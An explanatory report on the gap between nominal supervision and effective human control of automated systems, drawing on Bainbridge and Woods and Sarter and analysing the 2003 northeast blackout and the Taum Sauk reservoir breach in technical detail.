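# When Automation Held Control and People Only Supervised: Incidents in Power Grids, Aviation and Industrial Plants

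## What does it mean for authority to shift while people are still in charge?

Power grids, airliners and chemical plants run mostly under automatic control. Computers and simpler devices take measurements, compare them with targets and move valves, switches or wing flaps. A person in a control room or cockpit sets the goals, watches the displays and steps in when something looks wrong. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, and it is the usual way to run a large technical system.

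In some accidents and blackouts, the supervisor had the job title but little control. A duty roster may list who was responsible for a plant at three in the morning, but it doesn't show whether that person could have changed what the plant did.

This report uses three terms to distinguish holding authority from being formally in charge. *Control authority* is the power to determine what a system does at a given moment, whoever is formally in charge. *Nominal supervision* means that an organisation has assigned someone to oversee a system, but that person cannot in practice change the outcome. *Effective control* means that the supervisor has the information, time and means to change the outcome, and knows who or what holds control authority.

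Formal responsibility rarely shifts during an emergency. An aircraft's captain, for example, remains responsible for the flight. But control authority can move several times within a minute, from a person to a computer, from the computer to a protective device, and sometimes back again. The only sign may be a small change on a screen.

### A tank, a pump and a control room

A pump that fills a water tank shows how this happens. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a control loop in terms of a sensor, a controller and an actuator. At the tank, the sensor is a float that measures the water level. The controller is a small computer with two set points, or target values. It starts the pump when the water falls to 2 metres and stops it when the water reaches 4 metres. The actuator is the switch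 on the pump motor.

This is a closed loop because the tank's level and the pump affect each other. In an open loop, the pump would follow a preset schedule, such as twenty minutes in every hour, however full the tank was. In manual mode, a person would control the pump entirely. NIST also describes monitoring systems, in which the sensor has no direct connection to any actuator and a person reads the value and decides whether to act. A closed loop, unlike a monitoring system, goes ahead with an action unless the supervisor stops it.

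If the tank is thirty kilometres from the nearest employee, the utility needs a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which brings measurements and alarms to a control room and sends commands back. A server in the control room polls the equipment at the tank at fixed intervals; NIST gives five seconds and sixty seconds as examples. The operator sees the results on a screen and can send a command or a new set point. Between polls, the local controller keeps operating on its own.

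Some devices act without any input from the control room. In a power grid, protection relays disconnect equipment automatically when measurements cross a set limit, and most are programmed locally so that they need no instructions from the centre. The tank's equivalent would be a second float, at 4.3 metres, that cuts power to the motor directly. Refineries and chemical plants have a more elaborate version, the safety instrumented system, which uses its own sensors and logic to bring the process to a safe state and is often wholly separate from the ordinary controls.

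Designers have good reason to build systems this way, because control loops cycle in anything from milliseconds to minutes and people cannot reliably keep up with the fast ones. NIST makes this point in a list of design considerations, but in the same list it calls human oversight and control essential in most safety-critical operations. These two demands are in tension wherever a process is both dangerous and fast.

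Suppose the main float sticks at 3.5 metres while the pump is running and the water is rising by 10 centimetres a minute. The controller is set to stop the pump at 4 metres, so it leaves the pump on. Thirty kilometres away, the operator sees a level of 3.5 metres and a running pump, both of them normal. Five minutes later the true level passes 4 metres, and the pump keeps running. If the rim is at 4.5 metres and the tank has no second float, the operator has five more minutes before the tank overflows, and the screen, which refreshes once a minute, will still show 3.5. If the tank does have a second float, the pump loses power eight minutes after the main float sticks, and a start command from the operator then has no effect.

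The operator was in charge throughout, but control authority lay first with an automatic controller using a false value, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, and then with a switch that the control room could not override.

### What automation leaves for the operator to do

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by Lisanne Bainbridge that draws mainly on process plants, explains why it is unwise to rely on operators to pay attention. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to design them out of the system. Operators are then left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection put together with little thought. Usually they have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

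Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and in a few actions, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Operators also tend to have to take over when the process is already going wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

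Supervisors also have less context than manual operators did. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who steps in only when an alarm sounds hasn't had that time, and if they must act at once, they have to do so with minimal information.

Bainbridge argued that monitoring an automated system is close to impossible, for two reasons. First, laboratory research on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write a log doesn't fix this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Second, a person cannot check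 a computer's decisions in real time when it makes them faster and uses more variables than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, although the designers may have brought in the computer because they did not think human judgement was good enough.

Good automation can also hide a fault. If the tank springs a slow leak, the controller runs the pump a little more often and the level on the screen stays normal until the leak is too fast for the pump to keep up. Bainbridge called this camouflage and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously and that unusual changes in the variables should be monitored.

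Her remedies depend on how much time a failure allows. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can diagnose the fault and shut it down by hand. For somewhat faster failures, operators should rehearse on a realistic simulator until their responses are automatic. She saw no useful role for the operator in failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. These need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

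Bainbridge supports her argument with examples and does not measure how often supervision fails. The vigilance result comes from people staring at a display, which is a different setting from a control room with colleagues, telephones and routine adjustments. She also noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. She worried most about the most reliable systems, which almost never need anyone to step in and so may require the most spending on training. Three decades later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited her list in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three fields to see where the ironies persisted.

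### Seeing what the automation is doing, and redirecting it

Bainbridge wrote mostly about the person. Fifteen years later, in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA, Woods and Sarter (1998) blamed the coordination between person and machine. They drew on interviews with pilots and instructors, surveys, incident reports and full-mission simulator sessions. Summarizing what pilots had told them, they described cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct" when time was short.

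"Strong" refers to authority, which Woods and Sarter use to mean the range within which automation can act by itself. Problems tend to occur near the limits of that range. An autopilot can compensate for ice on a wing without the crew noticing until it nears its limit. The crew then takes over late and unprepared, when the aircraft is already hard to fly.

"Silent" refers to poor observability, by which Woods and Sarter mean that it takes a lot of mental work to get meaning out of the data, even when the data are on display. With the stuck float, the operator's screen shows a running pump and a level that has not moved for five minutes. Those readings contradict each other, but someone watching forty tanks will very likely miss it. Woods and Sarter proposed a demanding standard, that a good display helps people notice things they were not looking for, and most cockpit displays of the time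 fell short of it. Crews generally discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew straight through the altitude where they expected it to level off, and by then there might be little room to recover.

The third complaint, about direction, concerns what *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) calls directability, the ability of users to redirect the machine fluently when they see a need to. An off switch is a crude form of it. Woods and Sarter objected to designs that offer only full automation or full manual control, because a person who takes over in a deteriorating situation must then handle the entire problem without the automation's help.

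They expected surprises to be most likely where automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, where users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and where feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak. They rejected both of the usual verdicts, "human error" and "over-automation". A mode error, for example, requires both a person who has lost track of the current mode (the setting that determines which target the automation pursues and how it responds to inputs) and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes.

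Their main prescription was better feedback, together with more practice and simpler systems. That is persuasive for a descent that goes wrong over several minutes, but it helps much less when a protection relay opens in a fraction of a second, because even a perfect display would only show the operator what had already happened. Bainbridge's limit on fast failures still applies, and how far better displays can restore effective control depends largely on the time available. Adding more alarms is not an easy fix either. Woods and Sarter warned that adding an indicator for each new problem produces more data but less useful feedback.

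### Four questions for each incident

The working test below draws on the ideas of Bainbridge and of Woods and his colleagues, but it is this reference's own and not an established standard. It has four questions about the person on duty. If the answer to any of them is "no", supervision is nominal at that moment.

| Element | Question | How the tank operator could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Could the supervisor tell from the displays, at the time, what was going wrong? | The screen shows 3.5 metres while the tank fills to the rim |
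| Time | Was there long enough to notice, understand and act before the outcome was fixed? | The operator works out the fault in six minutes and had five |
| Means | Was there an action within reach that would have changed the outcome? | The stop command goes out over a dead telephone line |
| Knowledge of who holds authority | Did the supervisor know which person or device was determining what the system did? | The operator believes the pump is in manual mode, and it is in automatic |

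Drawing on studies of computer aids that share work with an operator, Bainbridge argued that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. Otherwise they run into the same trouble as a human team that never settled who was responsible for what. An operator can have accurate readings, enough time and a working switch, and still do nothing because the automation appears to be handling the problem.

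Researchers who study the oversight of AI have arrived at similar lists. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) require causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to means in the working test, and they say explicitly that a stop button that doesn't work does not count. Their knowledge condition covers both information and who holds authority. This report adds time as a separate condition because investigators can often reconstruct it to the second. It leaves out intentions because there is seldom reason to doubt that a flight crew wanted to land safely. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive in a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and the working test treats such lapses of attention as a problem of information.

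*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes an overseer's capability to act from the feasibility of an intervention in a given situation. It uses "authority" to mean permission, the access rights that an organisation grants. This is narrower than control authority. For example, the tank operator has full permission to run the pump but cannot start it once the second float has cut the power.

The answers can change during an incident. An operator may have effective control at four o'clock and none by ten past, so the questions need to be asked separately for each stage. The answers also don't establish whether stepping in would have been wise, since a supervisor with full effective control can make things worse.

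### Choice of cases

An incident qualifies if a person was on duty as supervisor, an automated system chose or carried out the decisive action, and an official investigation documents both. The third condition excludes many incidents known only from press reports or a manufacturer's account. Most of the qualifying incidents involve no machine learning. The automation is mostly conventional, such as relays with fixed limits, alarm software, and autopilots that follow rules engineers wrote. But the gap between nominal and effective control matters just as much where operators bring AI into control rooms.

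Cases chosen this way are good evidence of how supervision breaks down but poor evidence of how often it does. The accident files would hold the same kind of story whether supervisors caught 999 faults in every thousand or only nine in every ten, because most of the faults they caught would never reach an investigator. Woods and Sarter described the evidence as a funnel. Simulator sessions show many coordination problems between crews and automation. In daily operation such problems turn up occasionally and usually do no harm, because experienced people work around them. A small number end in near misses or accidents, and official reports come almost entirely from this last group. The familiar figure that human performance contributes to 70 or 75 per cent of aviation mishaps has the same limit, because it leaves out the flights on which a pilot put something right. Data from further up the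 funnel are hard to get. Bainbridge remarked that people who had collected figures on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them, partly because some kinds of error are more readily reported than others.

Hindsight can also mislead. An investigator who knows how an incident ended can set the crucial readings side by side, and readers then wonder how anyone missed them. To judge what information the operators had, an investigator has to consider those readings among everything else the displays showed at that moment.

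## What happened when grid operators did not know their alarms had failed?

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from northern Ohio across parts of eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario, an area home to an estimated 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The two governments ordered a joint inquiry on 15 August, and the fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). All the automation involved was conventional.

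The trouble began at FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio, including Cleveland and Akron. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the neighbouring grid to the south. Each company had a reliability coordinator, an organisation that watches over a wider region and can warn or instruct the companies in it. FirstEnergy's coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw 37 local grids, and AEP's was PJM Interconnection.

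Under a rule known as N-1, the grid must be able to lose any one line or generator without further failures, and after such a loss operators have 30 minutes to adjust the grid so that it could survive another. They check this with contingency analysis, software that simulates the loss of each important element in turn. According to the Task Force's modelling, at 15:05 that afternoon the grid would still have survived any one of more than 800 single failures, but it had less reserve than usual. Eastlake 5, a large generator near Cleveland, had shut down at 13:31, and an operator had already been phoning power plants for help with low voltages. FirstEnergy's staff thought this was normal for a hot day with heavy demand.

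### A repaired tool that nobody switched back on

MISO lost its view of the grid first. No control centre has a reading from every line, so many use a state estimator, software that computes the condition of the whole grid from the noisy measurements available. The software also needs data on which lines are in service. It searches for the voltages and power flows that best fit the readings. If nothing fits well enough, it produces a large mismatch or no solution.

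The estimator needs a correct list of the lines in service, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Two identical lines feed a city that uses 600 megawatts (MW), so each carries 300 MW. One line trips (disconnects automatically), and the other now carries all 600 MW. If the model still has both lines in service, it predicts 300 MW on the remaining line, where the meter reads 600 MW. No choice of voltages in the model can match the readings, so the estimator fails even though every meter is accurate.

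MISO had this problem twice in one afternoon. At about 12:15, its estimator produced a large mismatch because the model did not reflect an outage on a line belonging to the utility Cinergy. An analyst corrected the entry and had a good solution by 13:00. While working on the problem, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch, so the estimator would run only if someone started it by hand.

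MISO staff noticed this at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. A second line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, had hit a tree and tripped at 14:02. It was in PJM's territory, and MISO's model did not receive its status automatically. An engineer suspected this line, but at 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly said it was in service. The engineer spent the next twenty minutes looking for a solution with the line in service, until the operator phoned PJM to check. Contingency analysis succeeded at 15:41, and both tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

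Contingency analysis depends on the estimator and warns operators only when it finds a problem. When neither is running, operators get no warnings and can easily assume the grid is fine. MISO also regarded both tools as still under development, which may have made a gap of an hour or two seem unremarkable.

The Task Force's account is somewhat inconsistent here. In its main narrative, the tools were effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. But a separate summary of who saw what mentions a contingency analysis from around 15:00 with several hundred violations, some of them on FirstEnergy's grid, which MISO discussed with PJM. If the summary is right, MISO had some warning, but it was hard to pick out among hundreds of other violations.

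MISO had two other ways to spot trouble. Its computers received a signal whenever a circuit breaker opened on FirstEnergy's grid, but operators had to look up which line the breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms. Its tool for monitoring key groups of lines relied on an outage database that some companies updated only once a day. That evening, MISO learned from its breaker log that FirstEnergy had lost its first major line at 15:05.

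### Alarms that stopped without a signal

FirstEnergy's control room received its last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data accumulated until they overflowed the available memory. Some remote terminals failed within minutes. At 14:41 the main server running the alarm program failed too, and a backup took over its work, including the stalled program, but failed 13 minutes later.

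Each server failure sent an automatic page to FirstEnergy's IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still stuck. The IT staff had not told the operators about the failure and did not ask them afterwards whether alarms were coming through.

The control room still had most of its information. Measurements kept arriving, operators could still open and close breakers, and FirstEnergy's computers kept sending accurate data to MISO and AEP. But without alarms, operators would have had to page through many screens to find a line that had tripped. While both servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. The room had no wall map of the grid, and many of its paper chart recorders took their data from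 the failed servers, so their pens kept drawing a flat line at the last valid value. Someone mentioned "flatlining" in a conversation recorded at 15:01, but the Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported that the charts had failed.

Operators rely on alarms to tell them about changes, so a period without alarms ordinarily means that nothing important has changed. FirstEnergy's system had no separate signal for a failure of the alarms themselves, which is the gap Bainbridge had warned about twenty years earlier. The lack of alarms was still a clue, because scores of routine alarms would have printed over the same period on a typical day, as the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's operating rules, pointed out in its final report. To notice this, someone would have had to keep track of which routine alarms were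 missing.

### What the operators heard by telephone

The first of FirstEnergy's major lines to fail was Harding-Chamberlin, a 345-kilovolt line. It was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load when it touched an overgrown tree, and a relay disconnected it at 15:05:41. Its power moved to the other lines into Cleveland. Hanna-Juniper touched a tree and tripped at 15:32:03, and Star-South Canton did the same at 15:41:35. No alarm sounded in the control room for any of the three failures.

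At 14:32 AEP called FirstEnergy to ask about the Star-South Canton line, which had tripped at 14:27 and reconnected automatically. The FirstEnergy operator had seen no sign of the trip. At 14:51 the operators discussed the call with some concern, but let it drop because they had no evidence of their own. AEP called again at 15:19 to say that its relay had confirmed the trip. The operator replied that FirstEnergy had received no alarms and so saw no problem. FirstEnergy's failed alarms had now misled AEP as well, and a minute later AEP decided to treat its own correct data as a fluke and checked its relays for a fault.

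After the Hanna-Juniper line tripped, the control-room operators received several calls. Operators at the Mansfield and Perry power plants reported voltage spikes, and FirstEnergy's control centre in Reading, Pennsylvania, asked whether something had happened near Perry. At 15:36 MISO phoned about an overload that would follow if Hanna-Juniper failed, unaware that it had failed four minutes earlier. The control-room operators had begun to think that something was wrong, but they thought the problem was elsewhere. One suggested that it was on the local distribution wires "or somebody else's problem", since nothing was showing on the screens.

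At 15:42 the operator on the western desk told the IT staff that nothing seemed to be updating. The Task Force took this as the first evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the computer failure. NERC put the delay in recognising it at more than 90 minutes, but it was 88 minutes by the Task Force's times. The western desk's log has a 14:14 entry about lost alarms, but investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it later.

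The operators were slow to recognise the problem partly because they checked each report against their own displays and alarms. This is sensible when one caller disagrees with a working system, but their system was broken, so they rejected accurate reports. The reports were also scattered, because the operator responsible for voltages worked across the hall from the transmission operators, each kept a separate handwritten log, and the company had no systematic briefing at shift changes. Some callers got details wrong. A tree-trimming crew saw the Hanna-Juniper line hit a tree but reported it as Eastlake-Juniper, and the operator could see power flowing on Eastlake-Juniper. None of the operators had practised for an emergency like this on a simulator.

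Even after 15:42, FirstEnergy's staff were slow to understand what was happening. At 15:56 PJM called to say that another line, Sammis-Star, was above its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm it. FirstEnergy rated the line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of total electrical load), while PJM, MISO and AEP used an emergency limit of 1,076 MVA. FirstEnergy's staff still thought AEP must have lost something major.

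### Could the operators have cut off enough customers in time?

When lines are overloaded and power has no spare route, operators can disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied. This is called load shedding. In the Task Force's modelling, shedding 500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have raised the voltage at the Star substation from 91.7 to 95.6 per cent of normal, and shedding another 500 MW would have raised it to 96.6 per cent. This might not have saved the Star-South Canton line, which was about to hit the same tree again whatever the load. But the modelling indicated that it would have prevented the later loss of Sammis-Star, the line whose failure set off the wider blackout.

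The amount of load that operators needed to shed grew as more lines failed. Just before the Sammis-Star line tripped, it was 1,500 MW, more than a fifth of the demand in the Cleveland-Akron area. The Task Force concluded that shedding this much before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. But it also wrote that even a large cut might have come too late by 15:46, when FirstEnergy and its neighbours had begun to realise how serious the situation was. An earlier version of the same chapter, the Task Force's *How and Why the Blackout Began*, gave a less certain figure of at least 1,500 to 2,500 MW.

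FirstEnergy's operators probably could not have shed 1,500 MW of load from their desks in twenty minutes. They could disconnect few customers remotely, and the company's plan involved sending people out to operate switches by hand. That plan was meant for electricity shortages, with cuts rotating from one district to the next. FirstEnergy also had no equipment around Cleveland and Akron to shed load automatically when voltages fell.

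AEP and PJM had a better view of the overloads. They were arranging to cut scheduled power transfers by 350 MW to reduce the load on the Star-South Canton line. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes, and the line tripped while they were still discussing this one. Investigators later found that the cut would have made little difference because most of the line's load came from local demand.

FirstEnergy's operators did not try to shed load. They discussed a complete restart of the computer system with IT but decided against it because they would have had even less information during the restart. They sent staff to substations to read the equipment directly. At around 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that it looked as if they were losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

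### Why a relay treated a heavy load as a short circuit

As the 345-kilovolt lines failed, their power shifted to the smaller 138-kilovolt lines that served Cleveland and Akron. These began to heat up, sag and trip at 15:39. One of them, Dale-West Canton, carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for about twenty minutes before it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55. Two seconds later Sammis-Star tripped, although it had not touched anything.

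The relay that disconnected it was a distance relay, the most common protective device on transmission lines. It measures the voltage (V) and current (I) at its end of the line and calculates the apparent impedance, Z = V/I, in ohms. In a short circuit, the current rises sharply and the voltage falls, so Z becomes small. Z is smaller when the short circuit is closer, because there is less wire between it and the relay. A low value therefore indicates a fault and roughly how far away it is.

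The relay has three zones. The first covers about 80 per cent of the line and trips without delay. The second reaches slightly beyond the end of the line and trips after a short delay. The third reaches much further and typically waits one to two seconds. It is a backup in case equipment elsewhere fails to clear a fault. Because it covers distant faults, it has to respond to higher values of Z, which are closer to those a heavy load produces.

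The Sammis-Star line shows how this can go wrong. At its rated load of 1,310 MVA and normal voltage, each of its three conductors carries about 2,190 amperes at about 199 kilovolts relative to the ground. Dividing the voltage by the current gives 90.9 ohms. The Task Force's modelling put the line at 120 per cent of its rated current shortly before the trip, with the voltage at Star at 90.8 per cent of normal. Suppose, for illustration, that the third zone begins at 72 ohms, which is not the relay's actual setting.

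| Voltage (per cent of normal) | Current (per cent of rating) | Apparent impedance (ohms) | Below the illustrative 72-ohm limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90.9 | No |
| 90.8 | 100 | 82.5 | No |
| 100 | 120 | 75.7 | No |
| 90.8 | 120 | 68.7 | Yes |

In this example, the low voltage and high current together give the relay the same reading as a distant short circuit, so it opens the line once the delay runs out. Neither the voltage nor the current alone would have tripped it.

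The example leaves out the timing between voltage and current, which a real relay also measures. This timing differs between an ordinary load and a short circuit, which normally helps the relay tell them apart. This difference shrinks when a line carries a lot of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. Reactive flows on Sammis-Star were almost ten times higher than earlier in the day. The Task Force found that the relay had operated as designed.

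### Seven minutes of automatic tripping

After the Sammis-Star line was lost, power for northern Ohio shifted to other lines and overloaded them too. For the first three minutes the grid settled after each loss, but from 16:08:59 the failures came faster. At 16:10:38 the last 345-kilovolt line between Cleveland and Pennsylvania tripped, so power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit had to flow the long way around Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan surged to 3,700 MW, then reversed direction within two seconds.

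Relays along the way treated these surges as short circuits. By 16:10:45 they had cut off the north-east from the rest of the eastern grid without any action by operators. The isolated area had too little generation to meet its demand and broke into smaller pieces, most of which went dark. By 16:13, seven minutes after Sammis-Star tripped, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

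Automatic protection also limited the damage. It disconnected lines and generators before they were harmed, so they could help restore power, and the resulting separation protected the grid to the south and west. Most of New England kept its power, partly because devices shed load automatically.

But the Task Force criticised the third-zone settings and some second-zone relays that companies had set to behave the same way. Another thirteen important lines tripped on such relays in under five minutes. Without those trips, some overloaded lines might have held for 20 or 30 minutes, as Dale-West Canton had, and operators might have had time to recognise the problem and shed load. The Task Force acknowledged it could not predict how long the lines would have lasted. It concluded that these relays made the blackout spread much further and faster, but did not cause it.

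FirstEnergy's operators had an hour to act between the first line failure at 15:05:41 and the Sammis-Star trip at 16:05:57, but for more than half of it they did not know they needed to. Working alarms would have given them a real chance, though a narrower one than the N-1 rule assumes, because the second line failed 26 minutes after the first and the rule allows 30 minutes for recovery. Once Sammis-Star had tripped, the relays had control, and the cascade moved too fast for the operators to stop it. An alarm for failed alarms would have helped with the lack of information, but the speed of the cascade called for different relay settings and automatic load shedding.

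### Trees, planning and communication

The investigators disagreed on how to rank the causes. The Task Force's final report named four groups: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid, its operators' lack of awareness that afternoon, its failure to control trees, and weak support from MISO and PJM. The Task Force's interim chapter had listed only the last three. It added the first after further analysis showed how little safety margin FirstEnergy had left. Simulations suggested that voltages around Cleveland needed to stay above 95 per cent of normal, but FirstEnergy accepted voltages as low as 90 per cent.

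NERC used a stricter test, counting something as a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it and if all the causes together were enough to produce it. Low voltages and thin reserves did not meet this test, so NERC listed them as serious deficiencies. This fits the Task Force's finding that no electrical condition before 15:05 directly caused the blackout. Poor planning still mattered because it left the operators few ways to recover.

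Overgrown trees clearly met NERC's test for a cause. Three major lines failed in just over half an hour, on a calm day and within their ratings, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the failures were independent. Their common cause was years of neglected growth. Had FirstEnergy kept the routes clear, the alarm failure would probably have been only an IT problem. The alarm failure was still an important cause, and NERC counted it as one because operators who had known about the first line might have prevented what followed. Even with clear routes, the loss of the Perry nuclear plant could have brought down the area's voltage.

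Communication is the hardest factor to rank. According to the Task Force, the most critical factor that kept FirstEnergy from piecing the clues together was that its operators rarely shared them with each other. NERC agreed that communication in the control room was poor but called it a contributing factor, and concluded that better communication there would not have prevented the blackout. AEP's first call supports NERC's view. The operators discussed it fourteen minutes before the first line failed, but dismissed it because their alarms were quiet. NERC did count the IT staff's failure to tell the operators about the computer problems as a cause. When the backup server failed at 14:54, the IT staff knew that the functions it hosted had stopped. A call to the control room then would have given the operators eleven minutes' warning before Harding-Chamberlin tripped.

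## What happened when the control room was far from the plant?

FirstEnergy could at least send staff to its substations when its alarms failed. Supervisors who run a plant from another city depend more on their screens. Two accidents show different ways this can go wrong. In 2005 the remote operator of the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri had a working stop command but saw a false water level. In 2018 a monitoring centre for gas pipes in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, received correct warnings but could not shut off the gas. Both systems used conventional automation.

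### A reservoir with no river and no spillway

Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant. AmerenUE, the electricity company that owned it, pumped water up to a mountaintop reservoir when demand was low and let it run back down through turbines to generate electricity when demand was high. A ring of piled rock held the water in, with a ten-foot concrete wall along its crest. No river flowed into the reservoir, so its level depended on the pumps. The builders had left out a spillway, the channel that carries surplus water safely away. If the pumps ran too long, water would pour over the wall and onto the rock below.

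Dispatchers in St. Louis, about 90 miles from Taum Sauk, decided when to pump. They instructed operators at AmerenUE's Osage hydroelectric plant, who started and stopped Taum Sauk's pumps over a microwave link. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) is an independent panel's reconstruction of the accident for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees such dams. AmerenUE separately hired the engineering firm RIZZO to investigate.

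In the autumn of 2004, AmerenUE lined the reservoir with plastic sheeting to stop leaks and replaced its level instruments at the same time. The new system had three pressure sensors in a plastic pipe that ran down the inner slope to an elevation of about 1,500 feet. Pressure increases with depth, so a computer could calculate the water level from each sensor's reading and elevation. The operators' screens displayed the average of the three levels, and a programmable controller used the same average to stop the pumps. In December 2005, the controller was set to stop the first pump at 1,592 feet and the second at 1,594 feet.

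As a backup, two probes hung near the top of the wall. Water touching either probe would complete an electrical circuit and stop the pumps, whatever the pressure sensors showed. The probes were originally at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet. The rock had settled since the 1960s, and the lowest point of the wall was now at 1,597.0 feet.

The new, more accurate instruments made the reservoir less safe because AmerenUE did not adjust the full level to match them. RIZZO found that the old gauge board had sunk by about a foot along with the wall, so when it showed 1,596 feet, the water was at 1,595. The new sensors measured true elevation, but AmerenUE kept 1,596 feet as the full level. When full, the reservoir now held water a foot higher than before, and the gap below the lowest point of the wall shrank from two feet to one.

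### How three sensors gave the same wrong answer

To avoid bolt holes in the new liner, AmerenUE fastened the sensor pipes to steel cables instead of the concrete. Most of the fasteners were turnbuckles, which tighten or loosen as they turn, and the installers did not lock them in position. RIZZO thought moving water had shaken them loose, and that as few as a dozen turns could have undone some of them. The pipes then bowed sideways. Each sensor hung from the top of the wall on a cable of fixed length, so a bend in the pipe pulled the sensor up the slope.

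If the sensors rose four feet, to 1,504 feet, while the computer still assumed 1,500, every displayed level would be four feet too low. Near the top of the reservoir, one pump raised the water about a foot every 15 minutes.

| Minutes | True level (feet) | Depth above sensors (feet) | Displayed level (feet) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,595 | 91 | 1,591 | One pump is running |
| 15 | 1,596 | 92 | 1,592 | The pump keeps running |
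| 30 | 1,597 | 93 | 1,593 | Water reaches the lowest point of the wall |
| 45 | 1,598 | 94 | 1,594 | The controller stops the pump |

In this example, the pump sends water over the wall for 15 minutes and then stops as programmed. The example leaves out the backup probes and the water lost over the wall, which would slow the rise. More generally, the controller stops the pump at a true level of 1,594 feet plus the distance the sensors have risen, so the reservoir overflows if they have risen more than three feet.

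Averaging the three sensors did not help because all three were in the same pipe and rose together. If only one had drifted by four feet, the average would have been off by about 1.3 feet, and a comparison would have shown that its reading differed from the other two.

### Backup probes above the top of the wall

The backup probes should have caught this error, but AmerenUE and its contractor had made them harder to trigger over the previous year. On 30 November 2004, two weeks after the reservoir returned to service, a probe stopped a pump when the displayed level was only 1,595.0 feet. The next day an engineering contractor added a 60-second delay to prevent unwanted stops. In February 2005 he changed the program again to require both probes to be wet instead of just one. He later said he had done this for consistency, because he was making the same change to the low-water probes.

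This second change made false stops less likely and missed stops much more likely. If each probe failed to respond once in 100 times, a system that needed only one of them to respond would miss high water about once in 10,000 times, while a system that needed both would miss it about once in 50.

Someone also raised the probes. By the end of September 2005 they were at about 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 feet, and Hendron and colleagues could not find out when or why they had been moved. The top of the wall was at 1,598 feet where the probes hung, so they appeared to be safely below it, but 33 of the wall's panels elsewhere were lower than the upper probe. Since both probes had to be wet, the upper one set the effective limit, and the reservoir could overflow before the water reached it.

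A programming mistake in September 2005 had also disconnected the probes from one of the two pumps, but this made no difference because the other pump ran last on the night of the accident.

### What the plant's staff knew for over two months

On 25 September 2005, in wind and rain from the remnants of Hurricane Rita, workers saw water coming over the reservoir wall. An e-mail two days later compared it to "Niagara Falls". Staff immediately switched the plant to generating to lower the water level, which the display had shown as just under 1,596 feet.

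On the morning of 27 September, two employees drove up to the reservoir, climbed on top of their vehicle and found the water within four inches of the top of the wall. The display again showed 1,596 feet. Back at the plant, they noticed that one sensor was reading a foot higher than the other two. They removed it from the average, although they had just seen that the water was higher than the display showed, and added 0.4 feet to the average of the remaining two.

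In early October an inspection found that the supports had failed and the pipes had bent. Staff understood that this would make the displayed level lower than the real one. On 7 October they lowered the automatic stop for the last pump from 1,596 to 1,594 feet, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", one of them wrote.

An e-mail from the same day shows that they nearly found the second fault. Its writer reported that the probes were seven and four inches below the top of the wall, and pointed out that the lower one should have responded on 27 September, when the water was within four inches of the top. It had not, because the two measurements came from parts of the wall with different heights. He offered to lower the probes, but thought that their position kept waves from causing false stops.

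AmerenUE planned a proper repair. A diver visited on 11 October, engineers finished a preliminary design on 25 October, and all the parts had arrived by 23 November. But the company had trouble booking the diver and kept using the reservoir in the meantime.

The two-foot adjustment was a reasonable emergency measure. It raised the reservoir's tolerance for sensor error from one foot to three. But staff did not know how large the error was, and loose pipes could keep moving. RIZZO judged the adjustment not conservative enough and surmised that AmerenUE had relied on the probes as a backup in case the sensors got worse.

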